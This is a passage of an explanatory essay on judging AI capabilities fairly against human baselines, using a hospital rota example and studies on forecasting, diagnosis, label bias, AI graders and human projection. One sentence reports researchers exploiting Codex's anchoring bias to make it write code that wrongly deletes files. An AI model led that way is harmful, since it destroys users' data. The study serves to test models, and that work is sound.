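How a model reaches a correct answer still matters when it affects whether the model will succeed on other problems. Mitchell's group gave reasoning models puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule. The models received the colours as numbers, such as 8 for light blue. When people produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for models. Some of the models' other rules relied on properties of the code numbers. Such a rule would probably fail if someone numbered the colours differently, so a skeptic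 can object to it without any prejudice in favour of human methods. The models did badly when they received pictures instead, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then got the size of the grid wrong. Judging the models by their scores alone would therefore overestimate their grasp of the rules when they received numbers and underestimate it when they received pictures.

### Can people excuse any failure?

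If people can always blame a model's failures on auxiliary factors, they can credit it with any ability. The phrase "under ideal conditions" in Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence makes this worse, because not all help that improves performance is fair. A student in a mathematics exam would score higher with paper and a pencil or with the answer sheet, but only the paper and pencil are fair help.

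Millière and Rathkopf offer two conditions for excusing a failure. The factor blamed must actually lower performance, and it must be separate from the ability being tested. In Hu and Frank's experiment, having to state a judgement about grammar meets both conditions. Counting in the alphabet puzzles is a less clear case, because working out what comes next in an unfamiliar order might be part of making the analogy. The conditions don't settle every case, but they rule out excuses that nobody has tested.

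Skeptics can also argue that some failures show that an ability is missing. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everybody else's, the best explanation is that the student can't do arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but warn against using it too quickly. A failure may have another cause, and people who have an ability also make predictable mistakes. Researchers also have to decide how different a new problem must be from familiar ones, and which human traits the ability requires.

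These are good reasons not to conclude much from one failure, but they are weaker when failures continue after researchers have removed the likely causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro still had trouble with eight disks when its answers were shorter, and two copies of the model working together did even worse. The simplest explanation is that the model couldn't reliably do the task.

### "It only predicts the next word"

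Some skeptics try to avoid the question of what a success shows by saying that a language model "just" predicts the next word, so its successes can't be reasoning. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) object in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people who say this seldom specify what the model lacks.

Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, add that "it predicts the next word" and "it reasons" can both be true explanations of what a model does. To predict what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to get the logic right, by whatever means. Likewise, a brain scientist can describe a person's reasoning in terms of cells without showing that the person isn't reasoning. "It predicts the next word" is also true of both a model that writes good rotas and one that writes bad ones, so the managers can't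 use it to tell which they have.

The argument works better in some other cases. If a model says it is in pain, for example, its training on millions of human reports of pain may be enough to explain the words.

A more careful skeptic might say that passing a test is evidence of an ability only if there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability. For understanding language, the reason might be that the system can connect words to things in the world. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) finds a version of this rule in the work of Bender, Marcus and others, and proves that it has an absurd consequence.

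Suppose a skeptic gives these probabilities that a model understands language:

| | It connects words to things | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| After it passes a test | 80% | 20% |
| After it fails the test | 60% | 10% |

Passing raises the probability in both columns, but the rule requires the overall probability to be the same after a pass as after a failure. The skeptic can meet this requirement only by believing that a model that passes is less likely to connect words to things than one that fails. With these figures, the overall probability stays at 35% if the probability of that connection is 25% after a pass and 50% after a failure. By the same reasoning, as Rushing points out, a dustbin becomes more likely to connect words to things when it fails to answer a question.

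A skeptic can retreat to saying that passing is very weak evidence. Rushing replies that this usually has the same absurd result, unless passing is so common that nearly everything does it. That exception is plausible for language models. Nearly all of them can write a fluent letter, whatever else they can or can't do, so a fluent letter has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The skeptic can say this without a special rule about behaviour, and can still accept a harder test that models without the ability would usually fail.

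### Testing the excuse

The managers can test both explanations of their model's results, starting with a written prediction for each.

| | Enthusiast, about the failures | Skeptic, about the successes |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected factor | Long answers cause slips | The model copies familiar rotas |
| Change to the test | Ask for one day at a time | Rename the shifts and invent three new rules |
| Prediction if the suspicion is right | Large wards rise from 40% to at least 80%, and small wards hardly change | Small wards fall from 95% to below 60% |
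| Result that would count against it | Large wards stay below 50% | Small wards stay above 90% |

They should run the old and new versions on the same randomly chosen requests. The enthusiast's prompt can include the shifts already assigned, but not hints about the answer. The ward managers should also try the skeptic's altered requests, to check that the change doesn't simply make the task harder.

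They can also look at where the mistakes begin. *LEAD* (2026) describes experiments in which a model had to write down both its next move and the resulting position, so that researchers could tell a bad choice from a failure to keep track of the position. The hospital's model could similarly list each nurse's hours after every day. The model chose badly if the list is right but the next shift breaks a rule, and it miscounted the hours if the list is already wrong.

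Both predictions may come true, since a model can copy familiar rotas and also make mistakes in long ones. If the large wards reach only 45%, the enthusiast may suggest another factor but has to test it in the same way, on new requests. To scrutinise failures and successes equally, the managers could agree beforehand to run two such tests on each, whichever manager the first results favour.

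## Grading mistakes by the same standard for people and models

The managers find that one of the model's rotas gives Thursday's night shift to a nurse who doesn't exist. The skeptic says the model doesn't really understand rotas, because nobody who understood what a rota was for would invent a nurse. The enthusiast says ward managers make mistakes every month.

The skeptic argues that anyone with the ability would avoid this mistake, that the model made it, and therefore that the model lacks the ability. The conclusion follows if the first premise is true. One way to check that premise is to look for people who clearly have the ability and still make the mistake.

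### Mistakes that people make too

Many people who multiply two seven-digit numbers on paper will make a mistake, but nobody concludes that they can't multiply. People who hear a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" often remember hearing "sleep", which wasn't on it. These false memories don't show that people have no memory. Likewise, a model that cites a nonexistent book may still have learned a good deal about books. An occasional mistake shows that an ability is unreliable, and evaluators have to measure how unreliable it is.

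People also tend to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds fine, but the same reasoning would prove that cows are flowers. Psychologists call this a content effect. The subject matter sways a judgement that should depend only on the logic, in language models as well as in people.

The philosopher Thorstad argues in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that some of these apparent mistakes are reasonable, in models as well as in people. One of his examples is Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and the player must choose which to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an ace on one side, it has a two on the other". The logical choice is the ace and the seven, because only an ace without a two can break the rule. Fewer than 10% of people choose those cards,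 and most turn over the ace and the two. Dasgupta and colleagues gave versions of the puzzle to Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. It made the logical choice no more than about half the time and also tended to turn over the two.

Thorstad's defence comes from the psychologists Oaksford and Chater. In daily life, people seldom test a rule that a single exception would disprove. They want to know whether two things tend to go together, and if both things are rare, the ace and the two are the most informative cards. On this view, people and models are giving a good answer to a slightly different question. Chinchilla moved towards the logical choice after five rounds of practice, which suggests that it could do the logic once the practice showed that the task called for it. But the practice may just have taught it which cards to pick.

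His second case is stronger. Lin and Ng trained GPT-3 on descriptions of pairs of drugs, 85% of which reported no interaction. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and expected an unbiased model to choose each of five labels 20% of the time. After the full training, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" about 72% of the time. A pharmacist who knew nothing about two drugs except that most pairs don't interact should also favour "no interaction", and 72% is, if anything, too low.

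Anchoring is the tendency for estimates to stay close to a number people have just seen or heard, even an irrelevant one. In a famous experiment, people spun a wheel and then estimated how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates shifted towards the number they had spun. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) tests for a similar effect in Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI. Before each task, the researchers placed a function that began like the correct solution but ended with wrong lines. Codex became less accurate and often copied the wrong lines.

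Thorstad replies that a half-correct function is relevant to the task, unlike the number on a wheel, and that programmers rarely plant false code in their own requests. This defence is less convincing because the prompt also described what the program should do and gave examples of correct output, so a careful programmer would have noticed that the planted lines didn't fit. Neither Jones and Steinhardt nor Thorstad worked out how much trust in those lines would have been reasonable.

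Thorstad accepts that models show framing effects, in which a choice changes when someone describes the same options differently, and that these are undesirable. He also quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's complaint that people who defend human rationality recognise only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Thorstad argues that an apparent mistake is more likely to be a sensible response to the problem if very different systems make it. This argument is weaker when the systems are people and models, because models learn from human writing and may have picked up human mistakes from it.

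Such mistakes are common in models and depend on the prompt. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight human biases and collected 2.8 million responses. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases by up to 14.9% but made one worse. Comparing a model's biases with people's is therefore fairer when both are given the same wording.

### "People do that as well"

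The enthusiast's reply about ward managers is a fair answer to the claim that the model lacks an ability, but it doesn't show that the model is good enough for the job. If the hospital needs 95% of its rotas to follow every rule, and ward managers break a rule one week in six, a model that breaks one as often is also inadequate. A program that calculated drug doses with as many arithmetic errors as a tired nurse would be useless, since hospitals buy such programs to eliminate them.

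Workplaces have also had a long time to adapt to human mistakes. A second nurse checks the dose, and an employee whose manager forgets their holiday soon points it out. A model may make mistakes that these checks would miss. Jones and Steinhardt used what they had learned about Codex's biases to get it to write code that wrongly deleted files. A programmer might have made the same mistake, but the owner would still have lost the files.

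Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people lose confidence in a program after a mistake they would forgive in a person. Automation bias is the opposite: people accept a machine's answer too readily and overlook evidence against it. The managers can check themselves for both biases by imagining that a new colleague had written the rota. The skeptic should ask whether listing one nurse who doesn't exist would prove that the colleague didn't understand rotas. The enthusiast should ask whether they would let the colleague keep working unsupervised after that mistake.

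### Nine errors against twelve

A standard that treats people and models equally can still give some errors more weight than others. Suppose that in 100 rotas the ward managers make 12 ordinary errors, such as leaving too little rest between shifts, while the model makes seven ordinary errors and two odd ones, such as inventing a nurse. The model makes fewer errors, nine against 12. But if an odd error does three times as much harm as an ordinary one, because the ward finds out only when nobody arrives for the shift, the model's total harm is 7 + 2 × 3 = 13, and the ward managers' is 12.

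More generally, if an odd error costs c times as much as an ordinary one, the model does better when 7 + 2c is below 12, that is, when c is below 2.5. The managers can then find out what an unfilled night shift has cost the hospital in the past, instead of arguing about whether the model understands rotas. They also need more rotas, because with only two odd errors in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%.

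The result also depends on how many errors somebody catches in time. An invented nurse on a rota might be easy to spot because the name isn't on the staff list, or hard to spot because the rota looks complete.

| | Ward managers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 12 | 9 |
| Cost, if an odd error costs three times as much | 12 | 13 |
| Cost after a check that catches half the ordinary errors and 90% of the odd ones | 6 | 4.1 |
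| Cost after a check that catches half the ordinary errors and none of the odd ones | 6 | 9.5 |

Errors that happen together can be worse than the same number spread out. Suppose the hospital introduces a new rule about rest, and each of its 20 ward managers independently has a 5% chance of misreading it. On average, one ward gets a bad rota, and it can borrow nurses from the others. If one model writes all 20 rotas and has a 5% chance of misreading the rule everywhere, the average is still one bad rota, but when the model does misread the rule, all 20 wards have bad rotas in the same week. A second copy of the model would be a poor check because it would probably misread the rule too. But the hospital can correct a shared mistake with a single change to the prompt, while it would have to find and retrain a careless manager.

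It is reasonable to weight errors differently according to how much harm they do, how easy they are to detect and whether they are shared, but not just because they are strange, although a strange error may make people doubt the model's other work. The managers should agree on the weights before they count the errors. If they wait until afterwards, the skeptic will find reasons to count an odd error four times, so that the model loses with a weighted error total of 15 against 12, and the enthusiast will find reasons to count it twice, so that the model wins with 11 against 12.

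### Which people, and under what conditions?

The 12 errors are a human baseline, meaning the performance of specified people on the same task under stated conditions. Different people would have made a different number of errors.

| | A weak baseline | A strong baseline | The hospital's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Strangers recruited online | The hospital's best planners, as a team | The ward managers who write the rotas now |
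| Tools | A blank page | Planning software | Last month's rota, a phone and a spreadsheet |
| Time | Ten minutes | As long as they want | The usual afternoon |
| Motivation | A flat fee | A prize for the fewest errors | Colleagues who will complain |

The model beats people in the first column but not in the second, so an enthusiast and a skeptic can each make a true claim by choosing a different column. The hospital is deciding whether to replace its present arrangement, so it should use the third. If it were deciding whether to let ward managers use the model, it should compare managers who have it with managers who don't. People and models also need the same instructions and practice, which they didn't get in one of the disputes about grammar.

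### Have models caught up with superforecasters?

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of them for predictions, which it uses as the human baseline for ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two sides were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for the best system, from a company called Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

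Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters stopped taking part two years ago. They had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that forecasters do better in teams. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute needed a statistical adjustment to compare the two groups. Some systems could also see prediction-market prices, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. The company's earlier post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quotes a forecaster who noted that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

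Each side has something to gain. Good Judgment could lose customers if a program forecasts as well as its staff, and the institute's benchmark gets more attention when AI reaches a milestone. But the institute had itself listed the old baseline as a weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) wrote that he now thought models were close to the best people, a year after writing that they couldn't compete with them. He discloses that he has been working with an AI forecasting company.

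The objection about copying also applies to people. By August 2026, according to Dominus (2026), ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none had reliably beaten the market price they received. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. The human baseline may also favour people, because a median cancels out some individual mistakes. A reader of an earlier announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute complained that it compared a single model with the median of many superforecasters.

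Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of the old baseline by having professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same months. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). For the spring contest, Metaculus gives a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind the professionals to 2.37 ahead, which rules out a gap close to 20 points. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' lead "by a large margin" in these contests, but the margin is no longer large.

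The results are mixed. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. In another contest, the summer Metaculus Cup, forecasters on the site gave bots a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville reported that on 20 August a bot was in first place and people were in second and third.

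The best AI systems are now about as good as strong professionals at short-term questions of this kind. Good Judgment sells forecasts by teams who discuss and revise them, on questions that clients choose, and neither contest measures that work. Its evidence that those teams are still better than AI is its own client work, which it calls a small sample, and a few successful forecasts about American interest rates that it picked itself. Good Judgment has proposed a public contest with team discussion, updated forecasts and questions from decision makers, which would be a much better test.

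### Doctors without their books

In a 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with 21 physicians who had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, their usual sources of help. The system and the physicians worked through very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* by asking questions and ordering tests. The physicians diagnosed 20% of their cases correctly, and the best version of the system diagnosed 85.5%.

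The gap of about 65 percentage points therefore doesn't show how the system compares with doctors who can look things up, as doctors normally can. A skeptic can fairly object that the doctors worked without books, but can't tell from the preprint how much books would have narrowed the gap.

An enthusiast can't conclude that the system beats a hospital either, because the physicians were generalists. A real hospital would refer many of the hardest cases to specialists who could consult one another.

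### The same work under two labels

Even with a fair baseline, graders may mark work differently because they know who produced it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues showed raters rewritten passages, news summaries and persuasive texts, some by people and some by AI. The raters couldn't tell which was which without labels, but they preferred texts labelled "Human Generated" by more than 30%.

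Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, medical students rated exam questions as slightly less relevant and slightly less well worded when the questions were labelled as written by ChatGPT. Average ratings all lay between about 5.4 and 6.0 out of 7. The label shifted judgements of relevance in the wrong direction, because the students rated the questions that AI had actually written as more relevant than the human ones.

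Sometimes the label makes no detectable difference. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a very short story and told them that a person wrote it, that AI wrote it, or nothing about the author. The label had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, originality or enjoyment. But people who liked AI were more willing to recommend the story when it had the AI label, and this pattern did not appear with the human label. An average effect close to zero can hide enthusiasts who mark AI up and skeptics who mark it down. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, about 95% of the people who saw an AI label on a political message believed the label, but the message changed their views about as much as it did with a human label.

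The largest recent summary, the meta-analysis *Not all AI is created equal*, pools 440 results from 76,142 people and finds an average penalty against AI of 0.21 standard deviations. That would move a piece of work from the middle of the ratings to about the 42nd percentile. Individual results ranged from a penalty of 2.43 to a preference of 1.66, and a new study could plausibly find anything from a large penalty to a large preference. Reactions were worst to robots and milder to AI assistants. The analysis covers consumers' reactions to AI in general, so the average is only a rough guide to how graders treat identical work. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of 47 studies of journalism, found that effects on credibility were mostly absent or dependent on the circumstances, and that a few were positive.

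The managers can avoid most of the label effect by hiding the label from their graders. They can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to the model's marks, because they don't know how large the effect is in their own graders, or even which direction it goes in.

### When checkers trust the model too much

People who check a model's answers may defer to it instead of marking it down. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about it, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on three of their four questions.

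Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying it. The half who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong.

People had more time in the second study. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. The group with suggestions scored 73%, compared with 74% for the other group. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

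Some of this trust was reasonable, because someone who knows no Lojban but knows that the model is usually right should lean towards its answer. Worryingly, though, 20 minutes of research made people surer of wrong answers and no more accurate than the model. Recchia and colleagues didn't show anyone the same answers under a human expert's name, so the experiment can't separate trust in AI from trust in any source with a good record. The models are also old, and newer ones may make mistakes that are harder or easier to catch.

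### AI graders have favourites too

Evaluators often use one language model to grade another's work because it is cheap, but models also respond to labels saying who wrote the work. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write a blog post on each of ten topics and then judge all 30 posts under true labels, false labels and no labels. Claude chose its own post as the best 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels and 18.5% when its posts carried Gemini's name. True labels had the opposite effect on Gemini, which chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels but only 11.3% with true ones.

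Ten topics are too few to show which model favours itself most, and the three models are no longer current. A more useful result is that false labels shifted votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points, but shifted separate scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness by no more than 12. Labels seem to affect judgements less when the criteria are specific.

A rota's style is still visible when its label is hidden. *AI–AI bias* found that language models consistently preferred items described by another language model, while people's preferences were weaker and went in both directions. If the managers used a model to grade the rotas, it might favour the AI ones even with the labels hidden. They should first compare its marks with human graders' marks on a sample of both kinds.

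### How to grade the rotas

The checking program can find broken rules, but people have to judge whether a rota is fair to the staff and whether a note to the manager is helpful. The managers should write the rubric, or list of marking criteria, before anyone reads a rota. It should list the kinds of error and the points deducted for each. "Gives one nurse more than two weekends in a row: 1 point" leaves less room for argument than "shows poor judgement".

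Someone who won't be grading then copies the model's and the ward managers' rotas into one template. This person removes names and telltale phrases, leaves any mistakes in place, and gives each rota a random number. After marking, the graders guess who wrote each one. If half of 100 rotas came from the model and a grader guesses 60 or more correctly, the blinding has probably failed, and the managers should say so when they report the result.

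Two people, who could be the enthusiast and the skeptic, mark every rota without seeing each other's marks. They should report both how often they agreed and how often they would have agreed by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of the rotas at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), so 82% agreement would be no evidence that they were applying the same standard.

Some rotas will still be unclear, such as the one that left a shift open and asked the manager to find cover. The rubric should cover the cases the managers can foresee, for example by allowing an open shift only when there are too few nurses to fill it. For the rest, a third person who doesn't know who wrote the rota should decide, and that decision should apply to every similar rota, whoever wrote it. The managers should also calculate the result twice, counting every unclear rota first as a pass and then as a failure.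 If the model beats the ward managers in one calculation and loses in the other, the managers need a clearer rubric or more rotas before they can say which is better.

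## Predicting performance on tasks that were not tested

Once the graders finish, the managers know how often the model writes an acceptable rota for the hospital's nurses. They will soon want to know how well it would do work they haven't tested, such as writing the doctors' on-call rota or calculating overtime. Nobody can test a language model on everything people might ask of it, so people try a few tasks and guess how it will do on others. They usually base their guesses on experience with other people, which can be a poor guide to how a model will perform.

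### An easy failure and a hard success

If a job applicant can't add up a nurse's weekly hours, the managers won't let them near the Christmas rota. This is sensible. People learn to add before they learn to plan, planning a rota involves adding, and someone who is good at one task in a field is usually good at similar ones. Suppose applicants are either strong or weak planners, with these chances of success:

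| | Strong planner | Weak planner |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up a nurse's hours correctly | 95% | 60% |
| Writes a Christmas rota that breaks no rule | 60% | 10% |

Managers who think an applicant is equally likely to be strong or weak should expect a 35% chance that the applicant will write a good Christmas rota. If the applicant gets a sum wrong, the probability that they are strong falls to 11%, and the chance of a good rota falls to 16%. If the applicant instead writes a good rota first, the probability that they are strong rises to 86%, and the chance of getting a sum right rises from 78% to 90%.

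Now suppose a model gets 66% of sums and 66% of Christmas rotas right, and two managers judge it as they would a job applicant. The manager who sees it fail a sum will expect it to get 16% of the rotas right, which is 50 points too low. The manager who sees it write a good rota will expect it to get 90% of the sums right, which is 24 points too high. They reason in the same way but make opposite mistakes because they saw different results. Enthusiasts like to share successes on hard tasks, such as a new proof, and skeptics like to share failures on easy ones, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry", so each group's examples push its estimates further in the direction it already leans.

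### 414 mathematics questions

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection: people assume that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for a model. They start from what they call the ability model, in which everyone has one level of ability in a field and every task has one level of difficulty. A success on a hard task is then stronger evidence of high ability than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than a failure on a hard one. Designers of school tests use similar models to estimate what students can do. The trouble starts when people apply it to AI with the wrong difficulties:

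perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

Someone with λ = 0 doesn't project human difficulty onto AI at all, and someone with λ = 1 assumes that exactly the same tasks are hard for AI as for people.

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. But a question's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would get it right. ChatGPT got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

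Next, 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person had done on some of the questions, and 911 others predicted how ChatGPT had done. The 911 predicted an average of 80% for ChatGPT, which was very close to the truth. They expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and only 65% of the hardest. This overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones, and the errors nearly cancelled out. If people had been asked only for an overall figure, they would have appeared to judge ChatGPT well.

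Participants also saw how ChatGPT had done on one question and then revised their prediction for another. A success raised their confidence more if the question was hard for people. According to the regression, a success on a question that 87% of people got wrong added about 13 points more than a success on one that 7% got wrong. After failures, the corresponding difference was only about five points.

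How hard a task is for people can help predict whether a model will fail at it. Models fail more often on the METR tasks that take people longer. Someone who knows nothing else about a model can reasonably start by expecting it to fail more often on tasks that people find hard, but it is a mistake to keep that expectation after seeing results that don't fit it.

### Using AI for everything or for nothing

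Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects completely will never settle on using AI for only part of the work. If the AI beats people at hard questions, this person concludes that it is more able than people and must beat them at easy ones too. A person who starts out pessimistic may never use the AI, and so never see results that could change their mind.

In the next experiment, participants could learn from feedback. They made 60 choices between a person and an AI, and after each choice they saw whether the one they picked had solved the problem. People had solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI had solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. For half the participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. For the other half, it was a "black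 box". At the end, participants chose who should do ten problems of each type. Of those with Morgan, 34% gave every problem to the AI and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% of those with the black box.

The groups had only 59 and 58 people. An earlier version with about 150 people in each group also found that fewer people gave everything to the black box, but it did not find that more people chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux thought that many participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so the later version described the problems as grade-school and high-school problems. The evidence that a less human-like design reduces overuse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads to good decisions.

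Out of 20 problems, the best policy should solve 14.4, giving everything to the AI should solve 13.2, and giving everything to people should solve 10.1. An enthusiast who gave the AI every problem would therefore lose about one correct answer, while a skeptic who refused to use it would lose more than four. With other success rates, the skeptic could have done better than the enthusiast, so people can't tell which extreme is safer until they have measured performance on both types of task.

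### Useless answers and strange ones

Dreyfuss and Raux also worked with a real chatbot, Dewey, which answers questions on a parenting website. Dewey searches answers that people have checked and returns the closest match, so when it fails, it answers a question the parent didn't ask. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where to put the seat in the car, or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

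The researchers found five pairs of real failures in which parents had asked the same thing in different words. Other parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but rated one as a much less reasonable misunderstanding. Then 905 current or expecting parents each saw three good answers followed by two failures. Those who saw the less reasonable failures lowered their estimate of the accuracy of the chatbot, Dewey, by 80% more than the others did. When offered a link to Dewey or a link to parenting articles, 39% of them chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable failures. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about six people) had used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second (about 15).

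Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so people who stayed away because of a strange answer probably missed useful ones. But the experiment doesn't show how much a strange answer should have lowered their opinion of Dewey. A parent who knows nothing about a chatbot might reasonably guess that bad chatbots make more absurd mistakes than good ones. Testing this would require comparing the mistakes of many chatbots. Dewey also retrieves finished answers instead of writing its own, so its mistakes may differ from those of ChatGPT or Claude.

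### When the better model does worse

A wrong guess about what a model can do leads people to use it for the wrong work. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalisation function" for the way people make these guesses. The function describes how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly, once that person has seen its answer to another.

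The researchers collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to get a question right, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers had to search for pairs that led people to revise them. Dreyfuss and Raux think their ability model explains this pattern, because people expect someone who is good at mathematics to be good at physics but not necessarily at literature.

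Benchmarks usually give every model the same questions. In real use, people choose what to ask, partly according to what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore measure a model f by

performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of its work that people devote to question x, and t is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A model can improve on every question and still get a lower score, because people start giving it work it can't do.

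In one example, a model can do only arithmetic. A better model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users correctly limit the first model to arithmetic, and it gets everything right. When they see the better model do multivariable calculus, they assume it can do all mathematics and give it 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. It gets all the single-variable questions wrong, so its accuracy is only 67%.

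The better model still produced twice as many right answers. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong one loses c points, the better model scores 200 − 100c and the simpler one scores 100, so the simpler model scores higher when c is above 1. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with real models. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose for them when mistakes mattered little. But when mistakes mattered a lot, the most capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse, because people became too confident in them after a short interaction.

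The researchers trained a program on the survey answers to predict when people would change their minds, then used it to simulate which questions people would trust each model with. Nobody in the study deployed a model. The simulation shows that better models can lead to worse decisions when mistakes have serious consequences, but it doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals or offices, where people see many answers and can learn from them.

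### Uneven abilities in current models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date. A current model would probably get nearly all of the 414 school questions right, so people could no longer overestimate it by much on the easy ones. How strongly people project human difficulty onto current models is an open question, but the models' abilities are still uneven enough that doing so can mislead people.

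OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with known answers. A mathematician might expect anyone with that score to be very good at research, but a pre-release version of Astra solved only two of the 68 open Erdős problems that Bloom chose. Solving even two was remarkable, and far more than one would predict from the simple ability model for a system that also makes elementary mistakes in planning an experiment. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. They ranked it first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

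Gaps in models' abilities have also become harder to spot. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He thinks it still falls well behind people in some important areas, but no longer because of simple errors and invented facts. If he is right, people now see fewer failures on easy tasks, which would make them underestimate a model, and more successes on hard tasks, which would make them overestimate it. Repeating Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with a current model and realistic office tasks would test this.

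### From a benchmark to a job

Mitchell argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that beating experts on a test doesn't show that a model can do their job, though an employer may conclude that it does. Tests for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate hasn't memorised a large part of the internet. A bar exam may predict how a law graduate will do in practice without predicting how a model will do. A job also involves more than a list of separate, fixed tasks, because employees have to see how one task affects another and adapt when plans change.

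Mitchell cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Ten years later, there was a shortage of radiologists. This is good evidence that people shouldn't predict what will happen to a job from one of its tasks, but weaker evidence for Mitchell's broader claim that benchmark scores rarely predict what a system can do in the real world, since hospitals might need radiologists even if AI read every scan perfectly.

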